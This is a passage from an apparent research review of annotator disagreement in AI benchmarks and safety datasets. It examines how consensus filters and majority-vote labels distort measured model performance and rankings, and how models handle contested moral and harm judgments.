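Another way to find errors is to have annotators explain their labels and review them later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They chose 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if the people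 who had given it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it.

In one item, a text says that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and annotators had to decide whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text says cents, but later rejected that reason. The text gives only the lowest price, so it doesn't rule out $5. Two of the other three annotators still found the reason acceptable, so even a retracted label can look reasonable to others.

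After reading one another's reasons, annotators stood by 88.6% of their own. Removing the labels they no longer defended reduced the total from 878 to 749, counting each label once per item. One label per item would have made 500, so there were originally 378 extra labels. The 129 errors explain at most about a third of these, and the rest is variation that annotators still defended.

Chew and colleagues compared two definitions of error on the same data. The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus label were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, though this is partly circular because they identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. The odds that annotators later rejected their own reasons were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Much of the disagreement with the majority is therefore not error by the annotators' own standards.

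*ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic comments, comes closer to judgments of harm. Its annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then corrected errors and marked cases where more than one answer was correct, which raised agreement to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that annotators read a comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.

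Reviews of this kind can miss errors, because people are good at defending choices they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Such reviews can also overcount errors, if an annotator drops a defensible label after reading a more persuasive reason for another one.

### Missing context

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in a benchmark for medical AI. Physicians judged whether chatbot responses met set criteria and disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For 8,526 of these cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the user's prompt left out information or was ambiguously worded, and whether the medical question itself was uncertain.

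| Type of prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Uncertain medicine only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often when the medicine was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. If filling the gaps in incomplete prompts reduced disagreement on them to 13.2%, about 31% of the disagreements in this subset would disappear. This estimate is optimistic because prompts with gaps may also be harder in other ways.

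Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% could be slips or sincere differences over particular cases. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice.

### Why people prefer different responses

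*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of causes of disagreement in chatbot data. It examines two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of responses, MultiPref and an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

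The researchers read a sample of these pairs and coded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
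| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes, explain most of the disagreement. The table supports this less directly than it may seem. The last row covers the chatbot's errors, such as false claims, which some annotators may have missed and others may have noticed but considered minor. Only missing them is an annotator's error. But the table has no category for careless clicks. If an annotator chose at random between a long response and a short one, a researcher looking for a cause could easily attribute the disagreement to length.

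The percentages are also imprecise. Even with 100 coded pairs per dataset, the figures for errors would have a margin of seven or eight percentage points. When three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6, so they often assigned different causes to the same disagreement.

These figures don't transfer directly to benchmarks of values, because length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and a preference for shorter answers isn't a moral view. Safety and refusals contributed to a fair number of splits in MultiPref, such as one over a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, but to hardly any in HelpSteer2. The table shows that disagreement often has an understandable cause, but it doesn't show how often people disagree about harm because their values differ.

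### Filters that mistake dissent for carelessness

Some annotators click through a task without doing it, and teams often try to identify these spammers by how much they disagree with everyone else. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on two datasets that still included known spammers. One was the 350-conversation part of DICES, including the 19 of 123 raters whom the DICES team had removed for poor work. The other was a survey of 207 online workers about their jobs, 40 of whom its researchers had flagged.

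Fleisig and colleagues ranked annotators with three common methods. The first was each annotator's average kappa with the other annotators. The second, CrowdTruth, grew out of Aroyo and Welty's work and also measures agreement, but it penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how likely each annotator is to give the true answer. They then removed the lowest-ranked annotators, a few at a time.

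On the survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than keeping everyone. MACE and kappa helped slightly on DICES, and worked best when they removed only 2–4% of annotators. When more than about 5% were removed, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest annotators, and the data usually lost variety. Since 15–19% of annotators were spammers, a cautious filter leaves most of them in, while a stricter one removes honest people who disagree.

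The methods failed because they rely on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Most DICES ratings were "safe", so a spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with more of the other votes, and looks more reliable, than an honest rater who finds many of the conversations unsafe. The study covers only two datasets, and the original teams may have flagged some honest people as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence such as response times and test questions with known answers.

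*NUTMEG* (2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to reduce noise while keeping disagreement that follows group lines. This protects dissent that members of a group share, but probably not the sincere opinions of people who disagree with their own group. Such opinions may be common, since *Who and What?* (2026) found that variation in labels depended largely on how individuals reacted to particular items, more than on annotators' characteristics or the items alone.

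### Inferring each annotator's rules

If an annotator's dissent follows a pattern, researchers can try to work out the rule behind it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this with Annotator Policy Models. AI models first list safety-relevant concepts, such as weapons or medical advice, and mark which ones occur in each text. The researchers then fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version learns rules of the form "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject", and treats a text as safe unless a rule applies. Because every annotator's model uses the same concepts, researchers can compare the rules directly.

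The team first tested the method on five AI annotators. In one check, they told an AI model to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone. Across two datasets, the fitted models matched 71–83% of the AI annotators' labels. They don't explain the rest, and some of the inferred rules may be artifacts of the fitting process.

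Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the human ratings in DICES and compared each person's rules with those inferred from the experts' labels. They distinguish three sources of disagreement. Operational failure means annotators misunderstood the task. For example, some marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Policy ambiguity means the instructions left a question open, such as whether it is safe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting to a harmful remark. Value pluralism means people have different priorities. In one conversation, a user claimed the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

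The method is useful for deciding what to fix because it identifies specific misunderstandings without extra work from annotators. It doesn't show how much disagreement comes from each source, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and pluralism are often hard to tell apart. For example, disagreement over whether changing the subject is good enough could come from a gap in the instructions or a difference in values.

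### What share is error

On clear items, nearly all dissent is error. Careful annotators dissented less than 1% of the time in the uncontroversial kidney cases. On contested items, error probably explains less than half of the disagreement: about 40% for the kidney choices, counting sincere changes of mind as error, and at most a third for the surplus labels in natural language inference. The share could be higher for preferences between responses, given how often people reversed their choices after three days. None of these studies measured the share for requests like the lock question. To do that, researchers would have to ask a large and varied group about the same requests several times.

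The share of disagreement that comes from error also depends on how many candidate items are contested. Suppose five annotators vote on each of 1,000 items. Each annotator mislabels 2% of the clear items, and the annotators otherwise agree on these items. The contested items split the population 60–40.

| Candidate items | Filter | Clear items removed | Contested items removed | Clear share of removals |
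|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 clear, 100 contested | All 5 agree | 86 | 91 | 49% |
| 900 clear, 100 contested | At least 4 of 5 agree | 3 | 58 | 6% |
| 600 clear, 400 contested | All 5 agree | 58 | 365 | 14% |
| 600 clear, 400 contested | At least 4 of 5 agree | 2 | 230 | 1% |

If most candidate items are clear, about half of what a unanimity filter removes can be clear items on which one annotator slipped. A four-of-five filter keeps those items, so nearly everything it removes is contested. Real slips are less evenly spread than in this calculation, because careless annotators make many of them and confusing items cause more. A four-of-five filter would then remove more clear items than the table suggests, but a team that uses one still can't assume that it is mainly removing mistakes.

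## Whether filtered test sets overstate performance

A model's benchmark score can be higher than the share of people who agree with its answers, for two reasons. Majority-vote labels leave out the dissent on items that stay in the test, and a consensus filter removes the items with the most dissent. Researchers have measured the first effect fairly well but know much less about the second.

### The disagreement deconvolution

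*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why classifiers for tasks like spotting toxic comments scored well in tests but got a poor reception from users. The tests compared each decision with a single gold label, while users compared it with their own opinions. The paper therefore introduces a way to estimate what share of people would agree with each decision.

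Some votes are slips, so the method tries to recover each person's primary label rather than just count votes. The primary label is the answer a person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. The method has three steps.

The first step is to estimate how often people depart from their primary label. Call this probability p. As with the kidney choices, the chance that someone gives two different answers to the same yes-or-no question is r = 2p(1 − p), which gives

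p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few datasets have enough repeated answers to calculate this for every person and item. Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how divided the votes were and calculated one rate per group. In the group where 55–60% of votes were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p was about 17.6%.

The second step removes these departures from the votes. With two possible labels, the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

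(observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment with 60% "toxic" votes, the correction gives about 65%. The 3–2 vote on the lock question would also become about 65–35 if people were equally inconsistent about it. The correction raises the majority's share because random slips make a split look more even than it is. If p is larger than the minority's share, the method treats the whole minority as noise.

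In the third step, the researchers draw ten labels per comment from the corrected distribution and score the classifier against all of them. On the comment above, a classifier that answers "toxic" gets about 65% credit instead of full credit.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person answers the same question differently when asked again, depends only on lasting differences between people. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) adapts the method to emotion labels, with a separate error rate for each annotator.

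### How far scores fall

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an oracle, an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label and so is always right on an ordinary test. The table shows how the oracle scores against individual people's raw votes, and then against their estimated primary labels.

| Task | Measure | Against raw votes | Against primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | AUROC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
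| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Object recognition | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The toxicity data contains 1.8 million comments. The best published classifier had an AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, of 0.95. The oracle reaches only 0.73 against individual opinions, mainly because it detects just 49% of the cases in which a person finds a comment toxic. In the rest, most people disagreed with that person.

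The result for word meanings shows that the method barely changes a score when people agree. Object recognition is a less clear example because the oracle still loses almost nine points. Some of that loss may be ordinary error that the method didn't remove. The method assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over all the wrong answers, but someone who misjudges a picture of a cat will probably say "dog" rather than "truck". If 10% of votes were mistakes of this kind, the method would only change a 90–10 vote to about 91–9. The credibility figure is also rough because it is based on 50 articles.

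Gordon and colleagues treat the oracle's scores as the best that any classifier could achieve. This is true for accuracy, because no single answer matches more people's labels than the majority's. But AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks comments, and the oracle gives the same score to a comment that 45% of people find toxic and one that 5% find toxic. A classifier that ranked the first above the second could exceed the oracle's AUROC of 0.73.

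A fairer comparison scores one real classifier against both sets of labels. Gordon and colleagues trained a neural network on the toxicity data, using a popular design from a public competition. Its AUROC was 0.973 against the majority labels and 0.726 against the primary labels. Its precision, the share of its "toxic" verdicts that were correct, hardly changed (0.527 and 0.514), but its recall, the share of toxic cases it caught, fell from 0.827 to 0.499. Majority voting had mostly removed the judgments of people who objected to comments that most others accepted.

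The researchers checked their method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled three or more times, taking each person's most frequent answer as their true primary label. The method closed only about 36% of the gap in AUROC between single answers and these true labels. If it closed the same share of the gap across the whole dataset, a full correction would raise the oracle from 0.73 to about 0.80. Estimating p from how well similar annotators predict one another's votes instead gives 0.81. The exact figure is uncertain, but all these estimates are far below a perfect score.

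### What the lower score means

Gordon and colleagues didn't drop any items for low agreement, so these results measure the effect of aggregation rather than deletion. They object to dropping low-agreement items because it hides beliefs that users still hold, and because a deployed model will encounter such items anyway.

Their method can't undo a filter either. After a unanimity filter, all the recorded votes on each item agree, so there is nothing to correct and the oracle scores 100%, even though the public would still be divided on some of those items. In the earlier 1,000-item example, someone who always sided with the population's majority would match a random person's judgment 81% of the time on the candidate items and 93% of the time on those that pass a unanimity filter. The gold labels don't record the disagreement that remains after filtering.

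The limit applies to any single decision made for everyone, however good the model is. If 65% of people find a comment toxic and 35% don't, a website that shows or hides it for everyone will go against the judgment of at least 35%. The website could avoid this by letting users set their own filters.

A disagreement-adjusted score can also be too low. Someone who usually calls a comment toxic may not mind much if it stays up, but the method counts leaving it up as a full error. The method also gives every annotator one vote, so the easiest way for a developer to raise the score is still to please the majority. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

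### The right label for a different reason

Even on clear items, a high score may hide differences between people and models. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* looked for such differences in 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five tasks. The researchers chose short, clear scenarios that required moral judgment rather than just factual knowledge. Three annotators from a pool of five people with broadly Central European backgrounds labelled each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88–89% of items, excluding those without a usable majority.

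For three of the tasks, annotators and models also chose reasons from fixed lists. In the commonsense task, for example, they could pick one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The first two rows of the table show the overlap between two selections, which is the number of principles they share divided by the number that appear in either. The last two rows show how often two parties chose the same single reason.

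| Type of reason | Two people | Person and model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense task | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, deontology task | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

People and models overlap much less on reasons than on labels, but the same is true among people, so most of the shortfall is not specific to models. The person-and-model column includes four smaller open models, so the frontier models may do somewhat better than the column shows.

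Annotators and models differed most clearly in their reasons for judging excuses. In one item, a driver is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the deontology items, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common choice (38%), but the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. This difference could matter in new cases where an excuse is irrelevant but harmless, or shocking but valid. The study didn't test such cases, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

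The annotators' labels also show that people can disagree about items that an earlier group agreed on. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 88.1% of the time. If each item received three yes-or-no labels, about 18% of the items must have split the annotators 2–1, even though they came from a dataset already filtered for agreement. The share is probably lower in ETHICS as a whole, because the researchers avoided its most trivial items.

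### Filters that keep the hard items

Some teams filter in the opposite direction, removing easy items when models score so high that the test no longer separates them. This is called adversarial filtering, and the adversary is the model used to identify the easy items.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a common version of adversarial filtering called AFLite. It uses a language model, the adversary, to represent each item, then trains many simple classifiers on those representations, using random parts of the data. AFLite removes an item if enough of the classifiers label it correctly, and repeats the process until few easy items remain. The researchers used 18 language models as adversaries on four tests of language understanding and commonsense reasoning.

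On MNLI, a test of natural language inference, most of the models scored 80–90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, when guessing would score about 33%. How capable the same models appear therefore depends heavily on the filter.

Phang and colleagues also checked how much the original annotators of MNLI and a similar test, SNLI, had agreed on the surviving items. Stronger adversaries left items with lower agreement. Items that AFLite removed in its first round had consistently high agreement. The pattern appeared even though both tests had already dropped items on which fewer than three of five annotators agreed, which excluded some of the most divided cases.

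Low agreement could mean that these items are hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which. They recommend collecting more votes on such items and testing whether models can predict the label distribution. Scoring the items by majority label alone would make an adversarial test understate performance, because a model would lose points for reasonable answers.

Applying both filters doesn't produce a balanced test. In the 1,000-item example, about 85% of the model's errors after a four-of-five filter are on contested items. A second filter that kept only the errors would therefore leave mostly contested items, with labels that now look well supported. ETHICS selected its hard test set by model error, so that set may have this problem to some degree.

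### Whether the ranking of models changes

Many people use benchmarks to choose between models, so an inflated score matters less to them than a wrong ranking. A filter that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes only if some models are relatively better at contested items than others.

Suppose model A is right on 98% of clear items and 60% of contested ones, while model B is right on 96% and 70%. If contested items make up 40% of the test, B scores higher, 85.6% to 82.8%. If a filter reduces them to 7% of the test, A scores higher, 95.3% to 94.2%.

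No published study appears to have ranked the same models on a safety or values benchmark before and after a consensus filter to see how often this happens. The available evidence comes from related changes, such as using different annotators or deleting items for other reasons.

The closest study is *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which compared the labels of experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. The main analysis used only the 2,885 pairs (28% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Even among these pairs, the two groups gave different labels to 23.6% and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. Yet the six models ranked in the same order under either group's labels.

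The models kept their order partly by luck. One gap between neighbouring models was 11.1 percentage points, but the other four were under three points, and changing the group of annotators typically moved a model's win rate by about two. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha also estimated how likely such shifts are to change the order of at least one pair when more models share the same range of win rates.

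| Models in the ranking | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

A change in the ranking may only mean that two adjacent models swap places. The estimate also assumes that shifts are independent across models, but Jha had only six models to check this against, and models from the same developer may well shift together.

Deleting items can have a similar effect. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) kept between 30% and 70% of the items in five general benchmarks, such as MMLU. The overall order of models stayed mostly intact, but many close rankings changed. When pairs of models from different developers had scored within one percentage point of each other, 22–48% of them swapped places, depending on the benchmark and the share of items kept. The study didn't select items by annotator agreement,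 so a consensus filter could change rankings more or less than this.

Majority labels can make a ranking unstable even without filtering. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) recalculated rankings with random subsets of annotators. They compared majority vote with their own method, which estimates each annotator's reliability and gives partial credit for uncertain items. On MT-Bench, where annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses from six models, majority vote produced the least stable rankings. On a dataset about abusive conversations, where unanimity was 78.4%, all methods gave the same stable ranking, but there were only two systems to rank. On a small set of medical summaries, majority vote was slightly more stable than their method.

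A filtered test would probably produce a stable ranking of models, since its labels depend less on which annotators vote. But a ranking can be stable because the test omits the cases on which the models differ most.

Hidden disagreement can also affect which AI judge a team chooses to score other models. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared how well five judges identified toxic comments. The original raters had to pick one answer, although some who didn't choose "toxic" might have considered it reasonable too. Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions about how common this was, then measured how often each judge would agree with the raters on whether to allow or block a comment.

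If up to 20% of those answers came from raters who would also have accepted "toxic", the usual method of comparing judges with the majority label picked the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30%, it still picked Claude, which now matched only 55% of the decisions, while Mistral Small matched 84%. But measures that keep the full distribution of answers weren't always better. At 0%, some of them picked Mistral Small, which matched 6% of the decisions, compared with 61% for Claude. A later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It finds that standard methods can pick a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one its own approach selects.

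*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that some benchmark items have no stable best answer, such as pairs of nearly equivalent responses. Such items may be acceptable in training data, where noise averages out, but they are poor for ranking models if the benchmark treats one answer as the truth. Putting contested items back could therefore make a ranking worse if a team scores them badly. A fair comparison would score the same models on the filtered test and on the full set of candidate items, using individual votes for the contested ones. Teams that keep their deleted items and the votes on them could run this comparison without collecting new labels.

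## Whether language models do worse where people disagree

A consensus filter does the most damage if models do worse on the contested items it removes. The earlier example assumed they do, with 98% accuracy on clear items and 60% on contested ones. This is hard to check on real models because contested items have no single right answer, so researchers first have to decide what counts as doing worse.

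Suppose that 60% of people would call the lock question harmful. A model might fail to predict the split, for example by estimating that 95% would. It might show false confidence by calling the question harmful every time, as if nobody disagreed. Or it might respond badly, by lecturing someone locked out of their own shed or by helping a burglar. These failures can occur separately. Predicting public opinion accurately doesn't guarantee a good answer, and a model could sensibly ask whose lock it is without being able to predict public opinion at all.

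### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that also supplied the longer scenarios in ETHICS. They kept the commenters' 51,776 individual verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. To stop models from relying on memory, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral terms, then dropped any retelling that it still identified as coming from the forum. Only 7.2% of the posts were left, so these dilemmas may not be typical.

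Ten models judged each dilemma as acceptable or unacceptable, as many times as people had. The researchers then measured the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers. If people answered "acceptable" 55% of the time and a model did so 95% of the time, the gap would be 0.40.

| Respondent | Average gap |
|---|---|
| o1 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 |
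| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 |
| Panel of models | 0.22 |

Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't help. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The models came close to the human split when people nearly all agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap grew to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. In these cases, even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

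Models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The researchers sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups, such as honesty and care. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the values the models underused were mostly the less common ones. However, this compares a handful of models with many commenters, and a single commenter who judged hundreds of dilemmas would probably also mention the same few values repeatedly.

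### The majority-verdict baseline

The gap grows partly because of arithmetic. If a share c of people hold the majority view of a dilemma, a model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 1 − c. That gap is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do, although the model picks the more popular verdict both times.

The dilemmas fall into five groups of almost equal size, from 50–60% agreement to 90–100%. The table shows how three simple strategies would score at the middle of each group.

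| Human agreement (c) | Always the majority's verdict | Coin flip | Majority's verdict 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models do better, with a gap of 0.34, than a model that always gives the majority's verdict, which has a gap of 0.45. The overall averages are about the same, so the GPT models probably did no better than the majority-verdict model on the other dilemmas, and perhaps slightly worse. The majority-verdict model also declines more steeply from clear to contested dilemmas, so such a decline is weak evidence that a model has particular trouble with contested ones.

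Even allowing for the baseline, the models could have done better. A coin flip would have had a gap of only 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas, so a model that identified them as divided could have done far better than 0.34. Even without information about how divided people were, a model that gave the majority's verdict 75% of the time on every dilemma would have beaten every model in the study on average. The models also sometimes got the majority's verdict wrong. At temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, GPT-4o-mini had an average gap of 0.34. Always siding with the majority would have given a gap of about 0.25, so GPT-4o-mini must have sided with the minority fairly often.

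The gap is also hard to treat as a failure to predict, because Russo and colleagues told each model to be an "impartial moral evaluator" and asked for its own verdict, not how people would divide. A person with a settled opinion would also give much the same verdict 32 times, even while knowing that others disagree. In the kidney study described earlier, people gave their usual answer to controversial questions about 87% of the time. Someone that consistent would have a gap of about 0.37 on dilemmas that split people 55–45, slightly larger than the GPT models' 0.34. Russo and colleagues' study shows that repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for a crowd's, and it gives some evidence of false confidence, but it doesn't test whether the models could predict that people were divided.

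*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues, who had models predict human disagreement directly on several tasks and found that the models generally did poorly. The 2026 paper's title describes a similar result for emotions, with models predicting the usual label better than they predict how uncertain people are about it.

### Giving models a range of values

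Russo and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. They counted which values people mention when they discuss each topic. For each answer, they drew a small set of values at random, favoring common ones, and told the model to judge the dilemma by those values. One answer might give most weight to honesty and the next to family harmony.

This reduced the average gap from the panel's 0.22 to 0.08. On low-agreement dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The ten values the models mentioned most also fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations, such as loyalty and fairness, didn't improve on the panel, so the more specific values seem to matter.

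The 5-point gap from the human split on low-agreement dilemmas looks almost too small. Even if a model's answer probabilities matched the human split exactly, 32 independent answers would miss it by about 7 percentage points on average, by chance (0.8 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 32)). The researchers also drew the values from the same comments they used to test the method. Repeating the test on new dilemmas would show how much of the improvement is real.

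The method helps most when someone wants to simulate a crowd. A user who asks once would get a verdict based on a randomly drawn set of values, which isn't obviously better advice than they would get without the method. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users often see only one reply, and suggest that models could present several moral perspectives in a single answer.

### Ratings of borderline requests

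PluriHarms, the source of the lock question, measures disagreement about harm more directly. Li and colleagues had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They had written 64% of the requests to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm, and only 2% to fall at the two extremes.

They then had models predict the ratings for 50 of the requests. Some models got no examples. Others first saw ratings of the remaining 100 requests, either averaged across everyone or from the one person whose ratings they had to predict. The table shows the average distance between the predictions and individual ratings, on a scale converted to 0 to 1.

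| Model | No examples | Average ratings | Person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.386 | – | – |
| WildGuard, yes-or-no label | 0.403 | – | – |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.364 | – | – |
| SafetyAnalyst | – | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.196 |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.256 | 0.195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.261 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.255 | 0.201 |

The yes-or-no labels from WildGuard, a guard model, did slightly worse than random guesses. This is partly because a label can only count as 0 or 1, so when the rating is 0.5, either label is off by 0.5. WildGuard's estimated probability that a request is harmful can take any value between 0 and 1, but it was only a little more accurate.

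Always answering 0.5 is a harder baseline to beat than random guessing. If random guesses are spread evenly over the scale, their expected error for a rating r is (r − 0.5)² + 0.25, so an average error of 0.386 means that the average squared distance of the ratings from the midpoint is 0.136. Always answering 0.5 would therefore have an average error between 0.27 and 0.37. That is certainly lower than the error of WildGuard's labels and may be lower than that of its probabilities. GPT-4.1 without examples probably did better than this baseline, but perhaps not by much.

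The same calculation shows that people often gave ratings far from the middle, even though most of the requests were meant to be borderline. A request can be contested because many people are unsure about it, or because some are sure that it's harmful and others are sure that it isn't. If half of them rate it 0.2 and half 0.8, predicting the average is off by 0.3 for everyone. No model that gives one answer for everybody can avoid such errors. This may be why average ratings barely helped GPT-4.1, while a person's own ratings cut its error by about a quarter.

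A person's earlier ratings predict their later ones much better than their background does. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27%. People who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people tended to give lower ones. Some traits mattered only for certain topics. Race, for example, had no clear effect by itself but slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

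Traits, request features and their combinations together explained only about 31% of the variation. The rest includes individual reactions to particular requests and careless or inconsistent answers. Examples of someone's own ratings can reveal reactions that a list of traits misses. They also reveal simpler habits, such as avoiding the top of the scale, so the improvement from personal examples may partly reflect how people use the scale rather than what they value.

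PluriHarms is good evidence that models predict individual judgments of harm imperfectly. It doesn't show that they do worse where people disagree, because Li and colleagues didn't report errors separately for requests with high and low agreement. The yes-or-no labels show false confidence only in that a guard model of this kind can't label a request "borderline".

### Firm answers to ambiguous dilemmas

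Comparing how consistently a model answers clear and ambiguous questions makes false confidence easier to study. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with MoralChoice, a survey of 28 models that are now mostly outdated. Each question describes a situation and two possible actions. In a low-ambiguity question, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or hit them. In a high-ambiguity one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life.

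The researchers built the two sets differently. For the clear set, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios and kept only those in which a majority of three annotators judged one action clearly preferable, which left 687. For the ambiguous set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios, had a model write more in the same style, and selected 680. They didn't record how people's answers split on these scenarios, so the label "ambiguous" reflects the researchers' judgment.

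The team asked each question in six forms, combining three phrasings with two orders of the options, and sampled several answers to each form to allow for the effects of wording. Most models chose the sensible action in clear scenarios and divided their answers in ambiguous ones. Some of this division reflected the form of the question rather than careful thought, since many models answered each form firmly but changed their answer when the wording or order changed.

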